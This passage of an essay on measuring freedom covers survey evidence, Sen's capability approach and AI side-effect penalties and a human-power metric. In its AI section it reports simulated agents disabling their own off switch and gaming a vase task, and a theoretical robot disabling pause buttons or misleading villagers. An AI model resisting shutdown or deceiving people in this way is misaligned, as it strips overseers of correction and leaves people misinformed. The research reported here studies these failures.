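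Ferreira and colleagues reconcile the two studies by who restricts the choice. Participants in the laboratory could limit their own menus, while an insurance plan limits Mr Green's. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the survey paper, added that someone who picks her own menu loses no freedom overall by picking a short one. Le Lec and Tarroux had similarly argued that people who don't want a larger menu may still object if a government or a firm shortens it for them. The laboratory task also made the psychological burden of choosing more noticeable, since participants had to choose for themselves.

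The survey somewhat supports the idea that people fear mistakes. Among participants whose overall judgements fitted indirect utility, 158 departed from that rule when one list included the very bad hospital, and 131 of them favoured the shorter list. But the studies also differed in their goods, stakes and participants, and neither varied these one at a time, so this way of reconciling them remains a conjecture. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde also found, in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, that the same person's attitude can change from one menu to another.

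### What popular judgement can settle

The survey asked onlookers about small, hypothetical menus. Mr Green risked at most an unpleasant four days, and nobody in the story permanently lost an option or chose for people not yet born. Ferreira and colleagues warn that their method would be harder to apply to rare and complex decisions, such as buying a home, in which people form their preferences while deciding. They also leave open what happens when one person's choices harm others, as with consumption and climate change. A society deciding between Return, Open and Managed would face both difficulties.

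In the 2023 version, the researchers place their work in a tradition of using lay opinion to judge whether a principle is plausible, democratically desirable and politically feasible. The survey is most informative about plausibility. Most participants counted options even though they knew a good deal about the options' quality. The researchers read the survey as support for Foster's view that counting is natural when an evaluator knows nothing about preferences, but it fits better with Cote's distinction between the amount of freedom and its value. The design may have encouraged people to separate the two, since a question about the best hospital appeared on the same screen.

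If most people use the word this way, a government that ranked policies by reasonable preferences and called the result "freedom" would confuse its citizens. But the government wouldn't necessarily have to maximise the number of options. When participants compared a plan offering three much worse hospitals with a plan offering one excellent hospital, 69% said the longer list gave more freedom, but only 16% thought it was the better plan. People could similarly agree that Managed offers the most freedom and still reject it. Participants' overall judgements varied too much to provide a popular rule for weighing freedom against quality.

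The counting rule also depends on how an evaluator describes the options, and popular judgement cannot remove that dependence. Participants saw hospitals that were already separated and labelled A, B, C and D, so none of them had to decide whether two wings of a building were one hospital or two.

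## Sen's capability approach: what people are able to do and be

In the hospital survey, each patient's options were the hospitals on his insurance plan. But a plan can list a hospital 200 kilometres away, and some patients can't travel that far. Amartya Sen based his account of opportunity on the difference between what people have or are allowed to do and what they are really able to do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, he introduced the idea in a 1979 lecture and gave his most comprehensive account of it in *Development as Freedom* (1999).

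### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as riding a bicycle or being well nourished. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings they can choose from. It is an opportunity set whose options are lives the person could really lead.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) compares a famine victim with Mahatma Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. Neither was well nourished, so they had the same functioning. But Gandhi could have eaten and the famine victim could not, so their capability sets were very different.

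The political theorist Susan Okin objected that Sen stretches the word "freedom" too far, because good health and nourishment are hard to think of as freedoms. Sen replied that being well nourished is a functioning, and that the freedom is the ability to be well nourished, whether or not one chooses to be.

Goods and money are only means, and people differ in what they can do with them. A bicycle gives most adults a way to get to work, but not someone who can't use her legs. Similarly, Sen points out that a disabled person can do far less than an able-bodied person with exactly the same income. The circumstances that affect how much people can do with their means are known as conversion factors. Sen lists four kinds:

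- differences in body and mind, such as disability or proneness to illness
- shared resources, such as public health care and a helpful community
- the environment, including climate, epidemics and local crime
- a person's position relative to others

Sen cites Adam Smith's remark that the clothes people need "to appear in public without shame" depend on what others wear, so such clothes can cost more in a rich society.

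Farina, Peluso and Savaglio (2003), in *Ranking opportunity sets in the space of functionings*, found signs of such differences in European household data. Among Italians in the two lowest income fifths, the worst levels of education and health were more common in the South than in the North. This fits the idea that the same income goes further in some places than in others, but the data cover only what people achieved and don't prove that region was the cause.

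Conversion factors matter for both the restoration standard and the options standard. If people restore today's incomes, buildings and laws in a hotter climate, they may be able to do less with them than people can now. Open lets a society settle other planets, but living there isn't in the capability set of a citizen too frail for the journey.

Sen also distinguishes between being free to do something and doing it. He thinks there is a strong case for letting an immigrant keep her ancestral customs, but this isn't a case for her keeping them whether or not she wants to. By the same reasoning, someone can argue that later generations should be free to return to today's world without arguing that they should return.

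### Opportunity and process

Capabilities describe only the opportunity aspect of freedom, which Sen separates from the process by which people choose. He imagines a woman, Natasha, who decides to go out for the evening. If the authorities force her to stay at home, she loses both the opportunity to do what she wants and the freedom to decide for herself. If they order her to go out, she does what she would have done anyway, but they still violate the process aspect of her freedom.

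The two aspects can conflict. With equal medical care, women tend to live longer than men. Someone who cared only about an equal capability to live long could therefore argue for giving men more medical care. Sen thinks it would be unfair to give women less care for the same health problems, and that this unfairness could reasonably outweigh the gain in equality of capability. He concludes that capabilities are only one part of a theory of justice.

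A society could adopt Return, Open or Managed through a fair vote or a coup. The policy might leave later generations the same capability sets either way, so an evaluator who cares about the process has to judge the process separately.

### Whether to fix a list

To compare capability sets, an evaluator must decide which functionings to include. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who also developed the approach, proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment. She argues that governments should guarantee every citizen at least a threshold level of each. In her view, a theory of justice needs a list because freedom in general is too vague a goal, and some freedoms, such as a company's freedom to pollute, deserve no protection.

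Sen often lists capabilities himself but refuses to endorse one final list. He argues that leaving a capability off such a list would give it zero weight for every purpose and in every society. He has three main reasons for keeping the list open:

- **Different purposes need different lists.** The Human Development Index, which he helped to design, uses a very short list because its designers wanted a rough measure that they could calculate from available statistics.
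- **Social conditions change.** When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic health and elementary education. Sen now considers internet access important for all Indians.
- **Public discussion can reveal capabilities that people had overlooked.** Sen credits feminist economists with showing the importance of freedom from fixed family roles.

He also rejects a fixed order of priority. If nourishment always came before shelter, even a tiny improvement in people's diet would outweigh housing every homeless person.

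The disagreement between Sen and Nussbaum is narrower than it first appears. Nussbaum treats her list as open to revision, and Sen considers it extremely useful for defining minimal rights against deprivation. He mainly objects to theorists fixing a list without public discussion.

The choice of list can determine how the three policies rank. Suppose an evaluator gives an ordinary person's life in each outcome a score out of ten for health and for participation in public decisions.

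| Outcome | Health | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world | 6 | 6 |
| Farming regions | 4 | 9 |
| Great cities | 8 | 5 |
| Settled planets | 7 | 3 |
| Each managed society | 9 | 1 |

If only health is on the list, Managed ranks first, because its best score is 9, compared with 8 for Open and 6 for Return. If only participation is on the list, Open and Return tie at 9 and Managed scores 1. An administration that wanted to justify Managed could do so by leaving participation off the list.

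### Comparing capability sets

If the list has two functionings, each possible life is a point on a graph. Several measures assume that anyone who can reach a point can also have less of either functioning, so every point in the rectangle below and to the left of it is also available. Under this assumption, an option adds nothing if it is no better in any respect than one the person already has. Fayard and colleagues give the example of a person who can already walk to work and gains the option of going there on one leg.

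The economists Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu compare capability sets with a reference point, such as a poverty line. In the version that Fayard and colleagues adapt, a set that includes the reference point scores the distance from that point to the closest limit on what the person can achieve. A set that doesn't include it scores minus the distance from that point to the nearest life she can reach. An optimistic variant uses the farthest attainable point above the reference instead of the closest limit. The two versions can rank two sets in opposite orders. In one of the paper's examples, one set scores 1.00 by the closest limit and 4.03 by the farthest point, while another scores 2.00 and 2.83.

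Farina and colleagues derived a similar ranking from axioms. They choose a target and rank the sets of lives that don't reach it by how close the nearest life in each set comes. Their axioms require some choice around that nearest life, but a set doesn't rank higher for offering more choice unless this brings it closer to the target. They leave open how to justify using the same target for everybody.

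Xu has also proposed measuring a set by its whole area or volume, as with the shopper's budget earlier. Changing the units multiplies every area by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of sets. However, this measure gives all functionings equal importance. A person who can reach 10 for health and 3 for mobility has the same score, 30, as someone who can reach 3 for health and 10 for mobility, even if both care much more about health.

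Fayard and colleagues therefore weight each part of the area by its value to the person. Their measure is

Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da,

taken over the whole area that set A covers. Here v(a) is the value of life a to the person, and φ adjusts how much weight lives of different value receive. If φ is constant, the measure ranks sets by area alone.

In their numerical example, each life has two scores and its value is their sum. Set A contains only (10, 3). Set B contains eight evenly spread lives, from (1, 8) and (2, 7) to (8, 1). Set C contains (2, 10) and (5, 5). Set A covers an area of 10 × 3 = 30, and the average value of the points in that area is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. Its area weighted by value is therefore 30 × 6.5 = 195. The table compares this with other measures.

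| Measure | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best life | 13 | 9 | 12 | A |
| Value below which every life is available | 3 | 8 | 5 | B |
| Area | 30 | 36 | 35 | B |
| Area weighted by value | 195 | 204 | 210 | C |
| Area weighted by value squared | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | A |
| Area weighted by the square root of value | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | B |

Squaring the values gives extra weight to the best lives, so A comes first, because its single life is better than any in B or C. Taking the square root gives relatively more weight to less valuable lives, so B comes first. Each set therefore comes first under one of the three weightings. The formula lets people express different attitudes to choice, but an evaluator still has to find out which attitude a person has, a problem Fayard and colleagues leave to future work. The calculation can also become long, because with more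 than two functionings their exact method needs a separate term for every combination of the lives that no other life beats, or 1,023 terms for ten such lives.

The three policies score as follows on three of these measures, which use the health and participation scores and a reference point of 5 for each.

| Policy | Closest point | Farthest point | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 1 | 1.4 | 48 |
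| Open | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Managed | −4 | −4 | 9 |

Return ranks first by the closest-point measure because today's world is above the reference on both functionings. Open ranks first by the other two measures. Settled planets add nothing to Open's area because great cities score higher on both functionings, but they would count if the list of functionings included the ability to explore new places. The six managed societies count only once. Managed ranks last by all three measures, although this depends on the list including participation.

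### Asking people about their options

How people live is much easier to find out than how they could have lived. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme launched in 1990, covers health, education and income. Silva-Leander (2011) points out in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom* that such indices measure the functionings people have achieved. A survey of nutrition would put Gandhi on a fast in the same category as a famine victim, even though Gandhi could have eaten.

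Burchardt, Evans and Holder (2010), in *Measuring Inequality*, tried to get closer to capabilities by asking people about their autonomy, which they defined as the choice, control and empowerment a person has over her life. The British government funded the project as part of a framework for monitoring inequality. The researchers divided autonomy into three components, each with its own barriers:

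| Component | Barriers |
|---|---|
| Reflecting on one's own situation | Expectations that circumstances have lowered |
| Making decisions, or choosing to delegate them | Passivity or coercion |
| Having a wide range of good options | Social or economic constraints, or a lack of information, advice and support |

The researchers tested draft questions in 34 interviews, then put revised versions in a national survey with 1,071 respondents. The questions focused on household spending, work-life balance and relationships. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer in related ways, to build scales for active decision-making, coercion, and the range and quality of options.

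Asking several related questions can reveal differences that measuring achievements alone would miss. In the highest social class, 47% of respondents said they worked too much, but the group also reported a lot of choice and control over their employment. The researchers suggest that these people may have freely chosen their long hours. Someone who worked the same hours because they had no alternative would have less freedom of choice.

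However, respondents can report only the choices they believe they have, and the researchers warn that these may differ from the choices they actually have. Bob, who came to prefer farming after his government banned medical education, might say he had complete control over his career. None of the three scales covers self-reflection, although the researchers say their wider set of questions can identify people who may have lowered their expectations. Citizens raised by the administration in Managed to want nothing else could still report high autonomy.

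### Can anyone measure opportunity?

Silva-Leander argues that better questions would not solve the problem. Nobody can observe the options a person didn't take, so researchers have to infer them from her resources, choices or achievements. They therefore need a model that predicts how people with particular options will behave. But Sen rejects the assumption that people are so predictable, because they can set their own goals and even act against their own interests. For example, nobody could predict a religious fast from how much food a person has. Silva-Leander also uses Sugden's argument about original ways of living to show that people invent new options, so no list is ever complete.

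He proposes measuring autonomy in Immanuel Kant's sense instead, the capacity to live by laws one gives oneself. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can't give in to the Sirens' song. This leaves him fewer options, but on this view he is exercising his freedom. An evaluator would therefore look for valuable results that people achieved intentionally. She can't observe an individual's intentions, but societies make laws through public procedures, so she can check whether a law meets an accepted standard, such as a human rights convention, and whether the people subject to it consented through a fair process.

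This proposal is less convincing for permanent choices. Ulysses's crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens, but a generation that votes for Managed also binds its descendants, who had no chance to consent.

A more modest reply is that an evaluator doesn't always need to know the whole capability set. Without predicting what anyone will choose, she can check whether a village has enough food or whether a wheelchair user can board the bus. If people have done something, that is some evidence that others in similar circumstances could do it. The possibility that people will invent new ways of living hardly matters when the question is whether they can get enough to eat. Silva-Leander's argument is more of a problem for anyone comparing Open with Return, because that comparison requires knowing what later generations could do with great cities or settled planets.

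### Sustaining freedom for future people

In 1987 the Brundtland Commission, a United Nations body, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". The economist Robert Solow later proposed that each generation should leave the next whatever it needs for a standard of living at least as good as its own. Sen thought both definitions were incomplete because people also value things beyond their needs and living standards. They may want to save the spotted owl even if its extinction would not lower anyone's standard of living. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he proposed preserving people's freedoms today, and expanding them where possible, without compromising the capability of future generations to have similar or greater freedom.

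The capability approach doesn't require a generation to preserve everything it inherited. It can use up a metal if it leaves its successors another material that serves the same purposes. But if being able to live alongside wild owls is on the list of capabilities, no amount of money can make up for the owls' extinction. The list therefore affects which losses a generation can compensate for. Conversion factors affect how much a generation has to leave, because people in a hotter climate may need more resources to do the same things.

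Sen thinks public discussion should shape the list of capabilities. He wants that discussion to include the views of distant people, as a check on local prejudice, but people not yet born can't take part. A generation could still secure a minimum like Nussbaum's and leave its successors the education and institutions they need to revise the list. Managed would not do this if its administration didn't allow such revision.

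If sustaining freedom means losing none of it, all three policies fail, just as every policy fails the standard of exact restoration. Today's people can still adopt any of the policies, so all ten outcomes are open to them. Together, these outcomes cover an area of 59 on the scores for health and participation. Open keeps 95% of this area, Return 81% and Managed 15%. Sen's word "similar" allows for some loss, but he doesn't specify how much. If later generations must keep at least 90%, only Open passes. If 80% is enough, Return passes too. But if health is the only functioning on the list, only Managed passes at 90%, because its best score equals today's best of 9, while Open's is 8.

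## AI agents that keep options open: from reachable states to human power

Researchers who design AI agents have a practical reason to measure options. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't want it to break vases on the way, but she can't list everything it should leave alone. One solution is to reward the agent for doing its task and penalize it for closing off options. A computer has to calculate the penalty, so researchers must specify exactly which options count and which baseline to compare them with.

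### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues subtract β × d(s; s′) from the agent's reward at each step, where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, d measures how much worse s is than s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Because this is only a penalty, the agent can still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward is large enough.

Their measure of d is relative reachability:

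d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all N possible states x.

R(s; x) is the reachability defined in the first section, the agent's best chance of getting from s to x, with an optional discount for slow routes. For each state x, the formula measures how much less reachable x is from the current state than from the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The average of these losses over all states is d.

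The researchers tested the penalty in a small simulated grid where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't move it again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later. But after pushing it back, the agent stands on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the starting state exactly. An agent penalized for making the baseline unreachable therefore incurred the maximum penalty on both routes and took the short one. With relative reachability, the agent almost always took the longer route, because a box in the corner rules out many more states.

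The choice of baseline also affected what the agents did. In another simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt, since nobody could restore the starting state once the person had eaten. Using the world as it would be if the agent had never acted as the baseline removes this incentive but can create another. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, so that it broke as it would have without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the projected later effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that step only.

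The baseline matters just as much in the three-policy example. Suppose an evaluator treats the society as the agent and gives all ten outcomes equal weight. With Open as the baseline, Managed has a penalty of 0.3 because it loses farming regions, great cities and settled planets. Return keeps the farming regions and has a penalty of 0.2. The table shows the penalties for other baselines.

| Baseline | Return | Open | Managed |
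|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Return | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Managed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Today, with all ten outcomes reachable | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Today, with the five kinds of future weighted equally | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Any policy has a penalty of zero when it is its own baseline. With today's options as the baseline and equal weights, the penalty gives the same order as the counting rule and favours Managed. Weighting the five kinds of future equally puts Open first instead. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights to the formula because people value access to some states much more than to others, and they think an agent could learn the weights from human feedback. Those weights would bring back the value judgements that a simple average avoids.

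### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Their penalty, attainable utility preservation, charges an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the other goals i.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward for an action becomes

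R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for the task, λ is the weight of the penalty and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). For example, suppose the agent could earn 10 for each of two other goals by doing nothing now. If an action changes these amounts to 7 and 11, the penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 20, so the agent loses 0.2λ.

The researchers generated the other goals at random, reasoning that an agent's ability to pursue one goal is usually linked to its ability to pursue others. For instance, a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine loses the ability to make many different products. An agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. In the box simulation, five random goals were enough.

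Turner and colleagues compared several penalties in five small simulated worlds. Attainable utility preservation achieved the best outcome in all five, while relative reachability failed in two. In one, the agent put the rescued vase back on the belt, and in the other it disabled its own off switch. Being switched off would have prevented the agent from reaching other states, so disabling the switch let it reach more states than inaction would have. Relative reachability doesn't penalise such gains, whereas attainable utility preservation penalises both gains and losses. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it penalised gains and used the stepwise baseline.

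Penalising gains can also discourage changes that people would welcome. With Open as the baseline, a version of relative reachability that counts gains gives Managed a penalty of 0.9, for three outcomes lost and six gained. A society that invented a cure for a disease would also be penalised for the new options the cure created.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the penalty in SafeLife, a much larger set of simulated worlds with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent had to build patterns of grey cells while other cells appeared at random. The researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed existing green patterns, which did not affect its reward. The agent trained with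 the penalty earned 111% as much reward as one trained without a penalty, and caused 39% as many side effects.

Results on the other tasks were mixed. On one, the penalty removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on another the agent with the penalty earned less reward than the agent without it. A single extra goal worked best, which surprised the researchers. When they raised the penalty's weight enough, the agent stopped moving.

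### Whose options do the penalties protect?

Both formulas measure what the agent could do. Suppose a robot with a master key locks everyone in a building into their rooms. The robot can open the doors at any time, so it can still reach almost every arrangement of people and rooms. Relative reachability therefore gives it little or no penalty, even though the people have lost most of their options. In the three-policy example, the administration in Managed might still be able to build great cities, so a penalty based on what the administration can reach would not reflect what its citizens had lost.

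Turner and colleagues tried to preserve the agent's own ability to pursue the right goal once its designers supplied that goal. Preserving this ability protects people's options only if people can still correct and direct the agent, which is one reason the off switch matters so much in these tests.

Other researchers measure the options of people directly, using a quantity called empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the resulting states:

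Empowerment = max I(A; S′), taken over all ways of choosing the action A at random.

The mutual information I(A; S′) measures how many bits of information the resulting state S′ provides about the action A. If a person has four buttons that reliably produce four different results, her empowerment is 2 bits. If two buttons do the same thing, it falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the results have nothing to do with which button she presses, it is zero. Several researchers have designed assistants that try to increase a person's empowerment, because an assistant can do this without working out what the person wants.

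Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment doesn't measure which states a person or agent can reach. If an agent replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase, empowerment could stay the same, whereas relative reachability would count the loss of every state that requires the sushi. Similarly, if people lost access to great cities but gained access to one managed society, their empowerment might not change.

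Empowerment also doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. Suppose a person can press one of two buttons. One gives her tea or coffee at random, and the other gives her juice or water at random. You can always tell from the drink which button she pressed, so her empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if she could reliably choose between tea and coffee. But she can't be sure of getting any particular drink.

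### Building a measure of human power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure of human power that starts from goals and was partly inspired by Sen's capability approach. A goal is a set of states in which a person would have what she wants. The robot uses a list of possible goals and a model of how she would behave if she had each one, without trying to discover her actual goal. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, August 2026) revised the measure and derived most of its form from axioms.

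The calculation begins with a person's capability C to attain one goal. C is 1 in any state where she has attained the goal, and 0 in a final state where she hasn't. In every other state,

C(now) = γ × the expected value of C at the next step,

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. C is therefore her chance of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If γ is 0.99 and she is certain to attain the goal in ten steps, C is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Krakovna and colleagues' discounted reachability has the same form, but it assumes the agent follows the best possible plan. Heitzig and Potham use the person's predicted behaviour instead, including her mistakes.

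Heitzig and Potham's axioms for this step require C to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be zero only if she has no chance of attaining the goal, and to reach 1 only when she has attained it. C must also depend continuously on its possible values at the next step and rise with them, and a possibility common to two situations must not affect which one ranks higher. Many formulas meet these conditions. Heitzig and Potham chose simple discounting as the simplest, and call this a "pragmatic choice".

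The next step combines her capabilities for all possible goals into her individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the possible goals g.

Here the axioms fix almost everything. Heitzig and Potham reach the formula as follows.

1. The names of goals don't matter, greater capability for any goal increases power, and goals with equal capability in two situations don't affect how the situations compare. Adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together with continuity, these conditions imply that power depends on a sum in which each goal contributes some function of C.
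2. Reliability matters. If two goals each have a 50% chance, changing the chances to 60% and 40% increases power. The function must therefore curve upwards, as squaring does: 0.6² + 0.4² is 0.52, while 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.50.
3. Delaying all goals equally doesn't change how two situations compare. Only a power function, C^ζ with ζ greater than 1, satisfies this condition along with the others.
4. Power in unrelated areas of life adds up. If a person can choose among four jobs and, independently, among eight homes, she has 32 combinations. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so she has 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

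The axioms don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 for reasons of symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits. If chance picks one of the k outcomes with equal probability whatever she does, ζ = 2 gives her −log₂ k bits. They interpret this as the opposite case, in which nature has all the power and she has none. With ζ = 2, the random drinks are worth 0 bits, while a reliable choice between tea and coffee is worth 1 bit.

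The third step combines the power of different people:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people.

The axioms require P to treat everyone alike and to rise with each person's power. Again, people whose power is the same in two situations must not affect how the situations compare. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave P unchanged. Together with delay invariance and either of two further axioms, these requirements produce the exponential form. One of the two is that transferring power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases P, and the other is that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another. The outer logarithm comes from requiring power in unrelated areas to add up when there is only one person.

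The parameter ξ controls how strongly the formula protects the people with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each, or one yes-or-no choice, and ξ is 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses her last choice, her term alone becomes 1, so P is negative however much power the other gains. But with three people who start with 1 bit each, gains to the other two can compensate if each rises above 2 bits. ξ would have to be about 33 to keep gains to everyone else among the 8 billion people alive from outweighing the loss of one person's last choice. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to the idea of minimal individual rights.

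Finally, Heitzig and Potham combine P over time and across uncertain futures. The axioms leave three possible formulas for each step, and they choose the ones that favour steady power over time and less uncertainty, with nearer times counting for more. The robot then tends to choose actions with higher scores but doesn't always choose the highest-scoring one, in case the metric misses something important about power.

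### The three policies in bits

We can apply the metric to the three-policy example by treating the society as one person with ten possible goals, one for each outcome. We set ζ to 2 and leave out discounting. We also assume that the managed societies can certainly be reached, that each of Open's futures has a 90% chance of success, and that Return offers farming regions with certainty but only a 50% chance of restoring today's world.

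To calculate empowerment as well, suppose that a failed attempt at one future under Open is equally likely to end in either of the other two, and that a failed restoration under Return ends in farming regions.

| Policy | Sum over goals | Human power in bits | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | 6 × 1² = 6 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| Open | 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| Return | 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

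Both measures give the same order as the counting rule but, unlike that rule, account for uncertainty. If the chance of success under Open fell below about 65%, Return would have more human power than Open.

Managed drops to log₂ 1 = 0 bits and comes last if the six managed societies count as one goal, but it has 1.58 bits and comes first again if they count as three. Heitzig and Potham also require the list to include a goal that the present state satisfies, which adds 1 to every sum. This changes the number of bits but not the order in any of these cases.

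Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that the metric can be distorted if a list splits some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. But the metric can then be distorted by how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. Heitzig and Potham had warned in the 2025 version that goals consisting of single states "would not behave well" when someone refines the model.

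Krakovna and colleagues' objection to empowerment also applies to this metric, because it ignores what the goals are. If people lost the option of great cities but gained a seventh managed society that was equally attainable, measured human power would stay the same. Heitzig and Potham mention that a robot could weight the sum by its beliefs about which goals people probably have. The metric would then be closer to Kreps's formula for uncertain tastes, but evaluators would again have to say which goals matter.

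Another difficulty is that discounting gives distant options little weight. If settling other planets would take 300 years and γ is 0.99 per year, C is less than 0.05 even if success is certain. Once C is squared, the goal adds only about 0.002 to the sum, so a robot would lose almost nothing by making the goal impossible. Heitzig and Potham require some discounting because goals can become irrelevant over time. A designer who wants to protect distant options would need to set γ much closer to 1.

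### What a robot that maximised human power would do

Heitzig and Potham analyse four kinds of behaviour in toy models and offer the rest of their predictions as conjectures. In one toy model, a person sees a menu of k options and wants one of them, but she sometimes chooses wrongly, and more often when there are more options. Her chance of choosing correctly is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. The robot gives her the most power by offering about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1) options. If β is 3 and ζ is 2, this is 19 options, which give her 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options she would have only 1.5 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, because empowerment is calculated as if people never made such mistakes.

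Another model shows why the robot would ask for confirmation. A person gives one of two orders and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If she fails to confirm, she starts again. With γ = 0.99, her capability to get what she wants is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. Asking once is best because the delays and mistaken refusals caused by a second question outweigh the errors it prevents. If the action is irreversible, asking also leaves her in control for longer. The robot still obeys eventually, because otherwise she could never attain her goal.

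The robot would also make binding promises about how it will act. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one perfectly rational person is uncertain about the robot's behaviour, the robot can never reduce her power by committing to what it would have done anyway, because she can plan better when she knows how it will respond. Their proof assumes that the robot can't break the promise and that the person's goals don't depend on whether the robot makes it.

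In the fourth, more troubling model, the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and another that destroys it. The buttons give a person extra options, but she loses the robot's help while it is paused, and permanently if she destroys it. For most parameter values, the robot enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. This result relies partly on approximations and numerical calculation.

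Whether the robot leaves even its pause button enabled depends on how useful it is. When people have a lot of power with or without the robot, disabling both buttons scores higher on the metric than enabling only the pause button if p × γ × d is greater than 1, where p is the chance that the person will pause the robot at any step, γ is the robot's discount factor, and d is the number of bits its help adds. If its help adds 10 bits, the robot leaves the pause button on only when p is below about 10%. If it adds 50, the limit is about 2%. So the more people depend on the robot, the less likely it is to let them stop it. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness could disable the button by mistake when people most needed to correct it.

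Heitzig and Potham propose making the robot assume that it may break down or become corrupted, which would discourage it from making people dependent on it. They have not shown that this would keep the pause button enabled.

Their other predictions are conjectures without formal analysis. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, to avoid giving people the means to harm one another, and usually to divide resources equally. But it might gain more power for itself than for people. For instance, it might do research and share the findings, some of which people can't understand.

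Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might mislead people about one another. Suppose a village shares a well, and each villager will help maintain it only if she thinks the others will. If the villagers correctly believe that most people won't help, the well fails and they all lose options. A robot could increase their power by convincing each of them that the others will help. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would mislead people only when this increases human power as the metric defines it. But the metric doesn't count being misled as a loss, so a villager's score could rise even as she becomes worse informed. They suggest adding a penalty for differences between what people expect one another to do and what the robot predicts they will do.

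### Tests in small simulated worlds

The evidence that such a robot would behave well is limited. Heitzig and Potham ran one experiment in 2025, in a small grid with a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach, and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the metric can produce helpful behaviour without the robot being told a person's actual goal. But the simulation included only one person, so it couldn't test how the metric distributes power among people. The 2026 version leaves experiments to a later paper.

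In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied how an assistant that helps one person affects others. Their simulated worlds are five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander each try to reach their own goals, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it.

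They measured empowerment as the mutual information between a person's next three actions and the state that follows, given how everyone actually behaves. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over time was lower than it would have been had the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
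|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

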